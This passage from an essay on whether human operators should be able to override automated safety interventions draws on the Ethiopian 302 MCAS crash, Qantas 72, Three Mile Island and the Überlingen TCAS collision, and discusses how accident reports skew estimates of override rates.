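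Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain only partly corrected the nose-down trim from the first activation of MCAS. He fully countered the second activation, but not the trim left over from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

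The crew used the right switches to cut out the electric trim, but they did so while the stabiliser was pointing the nose down, and they could not get the manual trim to work. The aircraft was flying fast with high engine power, which makes the manual trim wheel much harder to turn, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, two short electric trim movements showed that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

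Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's EAIB, attributes the crash to MCAS. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the report concluded that recovery was impossible without a suitable procedure or training. The NTSB replied that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all MAX operators four months before the crash, and argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. French investigators also criticised the Ethiopian report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

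How one judges the pilots' actions depends largely on the moment in question. Early on, they could have trimmed fully and then used the cutout switches. Once the aircraft was fast and badly out of trim, the same switches gave much less help. Designers can learn more from the fact that two of the three crews that faced this failure lost control, one of them after receiving written instructions.

### New rules on what designers may assume

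Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading, which reduces the number of wrong interventions. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling on the column, the movement they naturally make first.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger before assuming that crews will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions, and displays that show crews which action is most urgent. According to the FAA's *N 8110.120*, a US law now requires manufacturers to tell the agency about systems that operate safety-critical functions without a command from the crew, including how these systems can fail.

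Rules on response times have changed more slowly. A review by GAMA (2023), an aircraft manufacturers' association, made recommendations on pilot response time and on choosing test pilots who represent ordinary crews. The FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sets out general principles and warns that automation can bring new risks by changing pilots' tasks.

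Sherry and Bashatah (2025) make a similar case for autonomous systems more widely in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*. They argue that the operator has become an "intervener", so standards for how quickly people respond need updating. A longer standard response time would help, but one number cannot cover both an isolated fault and the same fault hidden among five alerts.

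### A dive that pilots could not stop in time

The pilots of Qantas flight 72 could not immediately override a wrong automated intervention. The Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received contradictory warnings that the aircraft was close to stalling and that it was flying too fast.

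A few minutes later the nose dropped sharply. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), the flight-control computers had accepted a false angle-of-attack reading and acted to prevent a stall. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It recovered after losing about 200 metres, then dropped again, less sharply, before landing safely. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

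Unlike the original MCAS, the Airbus system compared several sensors. When a reading jumped, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But they could accept a second false jump if it arrived just as this period ended, so having several sensors didn't always protect the aircraft.

The command to lower the nose lasted less than two seconds. Even with a softer limit, the captain would have needed part of that time to notice the movement and pull back, and by then unbelted passengers would already have been leaving their seats. An easier override could at most have reduced the injuries, but better filtering of the readings could have prevented them.

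Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off the faulty unit, and later changed the software. In December 2008 another Qantas crew had the same kind of fault, followed the procedure and landed without a dive. That doesn't prove the procedure prevented a dive, because the fault had also occurred in 2006 without affecting the aircraft's path.

### Operators who turned off the cooling

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode automation that had responded correctly. On 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed again seconds later, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

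About two minutes into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, falling pressure triggered emergency pumps that forced water into the reactor. Within a few minutes, operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They did not discover for more than two hours that an open valve was letting coolant escape, and about half the reactor core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

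The commission's 1979 report also explains why the operators' decision made sense to them. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The level was rising, and their training had emphasised not letting the tank fill completely. But steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank while the reactor was losing water. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core.

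The operators also wrongly thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve were high, but they did not seem unusual because the valve had leaked before the accident. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a direct indication of the valve's position and better training. It still let operators of this type of reactor stop the emergency pumps, but only on evidence that the core was being cooled. For example, they could stop the pumps once the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the cooling water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point.

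### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, pilots over the German town of Überlingen had to choose between an automated instruction and a human one. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a system that issues climb and descend instructions. Radar records show that pilots often fail to follow these instructions correctly.

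A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who soon repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its first instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

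The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either crew. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio shortly before the collision, but the controller did not take in the message. He was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the radar's visual collision warning.

German investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on conflicts between TCAS and a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an aid and gave great weight to the controller's instructions. So when the crew followed the controller, they were not simply ignoring a rule that everyone understood.

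International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller gives a conflicting instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite of what it was told. Pilots needed both changes because the Boeing's crew died even though they had followed TCAS.

### Should operators always be able to override?

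The two Lion Air flights are the best argument for an override. No engineer had foreseen that a wrongly calibrated sensor would activate MCAS again and again, but the first flight's captain stopped it with the cutout switches even though he did not know what MCAS was. Without the switches, his flight might have crashed as the second one did.

But the second Lion Air crew and the Ethiopian crew had the same switches. In the earlier formula, the benefit of allowing overrides depends on $r_w$, the chance that the operator overrides a wrong intervention. Boeing assumed in its analysis that this chance was close to 1. The true value can be much lower if operators don't connect the switch with the problem, or if using it leaves the aircraft out of trim.

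Three Mile Island supports the opposite rule, since the core would probably have survived if the operators had been unable to reduce the emergency cooling. But a permanent ban on reducing it would also prevent operators from stopping pumps that start needlessly, which can overfill the system and force water out through its valves. The condition that regulators introduced is better than either extreme because it reduces $r_r$, the chance of overriding a correct intervention, while still letting operators stop a needless one.

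Preventing the Überlingen crew from overriding TCAS would have required TCAS to fly the aircraft itself. That might have prevented the collision, but the crew also could not have rejected a wrong instruction. The new rule instead sets which instruction takes priority, so pilots don't have to work it out half a minute before a possible collision.

Giving all operators the right to override would have changed little in most of these accidents, because the operators already had it. In the MAX crashes, the pilots needed a reliable angle-of-attack reading and an override that started with the aircraft in trim. At Three Mile Island, the operators needed to know whether the relief valve was open, and at Überlingen, the crew needed to know that the other aircraft was also descending. Qantas 72 is different because no display or switch could have given the captain enough time to respond.

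### What accident reports leave out

Readers of an accident report know the outcome, so the important clue seems obvious. The Lion Air captain had a shaking column, several alerts, a heavy aircraft and a colleague busy with a checklist. Even a report that describes all of this can make the stabiliser stand out more than it did in the cockpit. *Perspectives on Human Error* warns that the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the failure. American and French criticism of the Ethiopian report was roughly that the search can also stop too early at a machine.

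Investigators can establish what happened more reliably than what would have happened otherwise. For example, the flight recorder shows when the Ethiopian Airlines crew used electric trim, but not whether an average crew would have recovered. Simulators help answer such questions, although the pilots in them usually know that something is about to go wrong.

Reports also leave out most uneventful successes. In *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, respondents reported about three surprises a year each. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, so few would reach an accident investigator.

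This selection can make operators look worse than they are. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong interventions and operators correct 95 of them. It also makes 100 right interventions, and operators override five of them. If only the failures cause accidents, the accident files will contain ten cases, all of them operator failures. A designer cannot estimate $r_w$ or $r_r$ from such files.

Routine records can supply part of what accident investigations lack. Boeing told KNKT of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 that had a stall warning like Lion Air's. Of these, 21 returned, three diverted and five continued to their destination. These figures show what crews usually do about a false stall warning, but not how they handle MCAS, which was present on only one of the 30 flights.

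Several of these accidents also followed a similar event that had ended without disaster. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio reduced emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions, but they did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there. In 2001, two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the opposing one from TCAS. Lion Air had only one night to learn from flight 043, and the log entry did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches.
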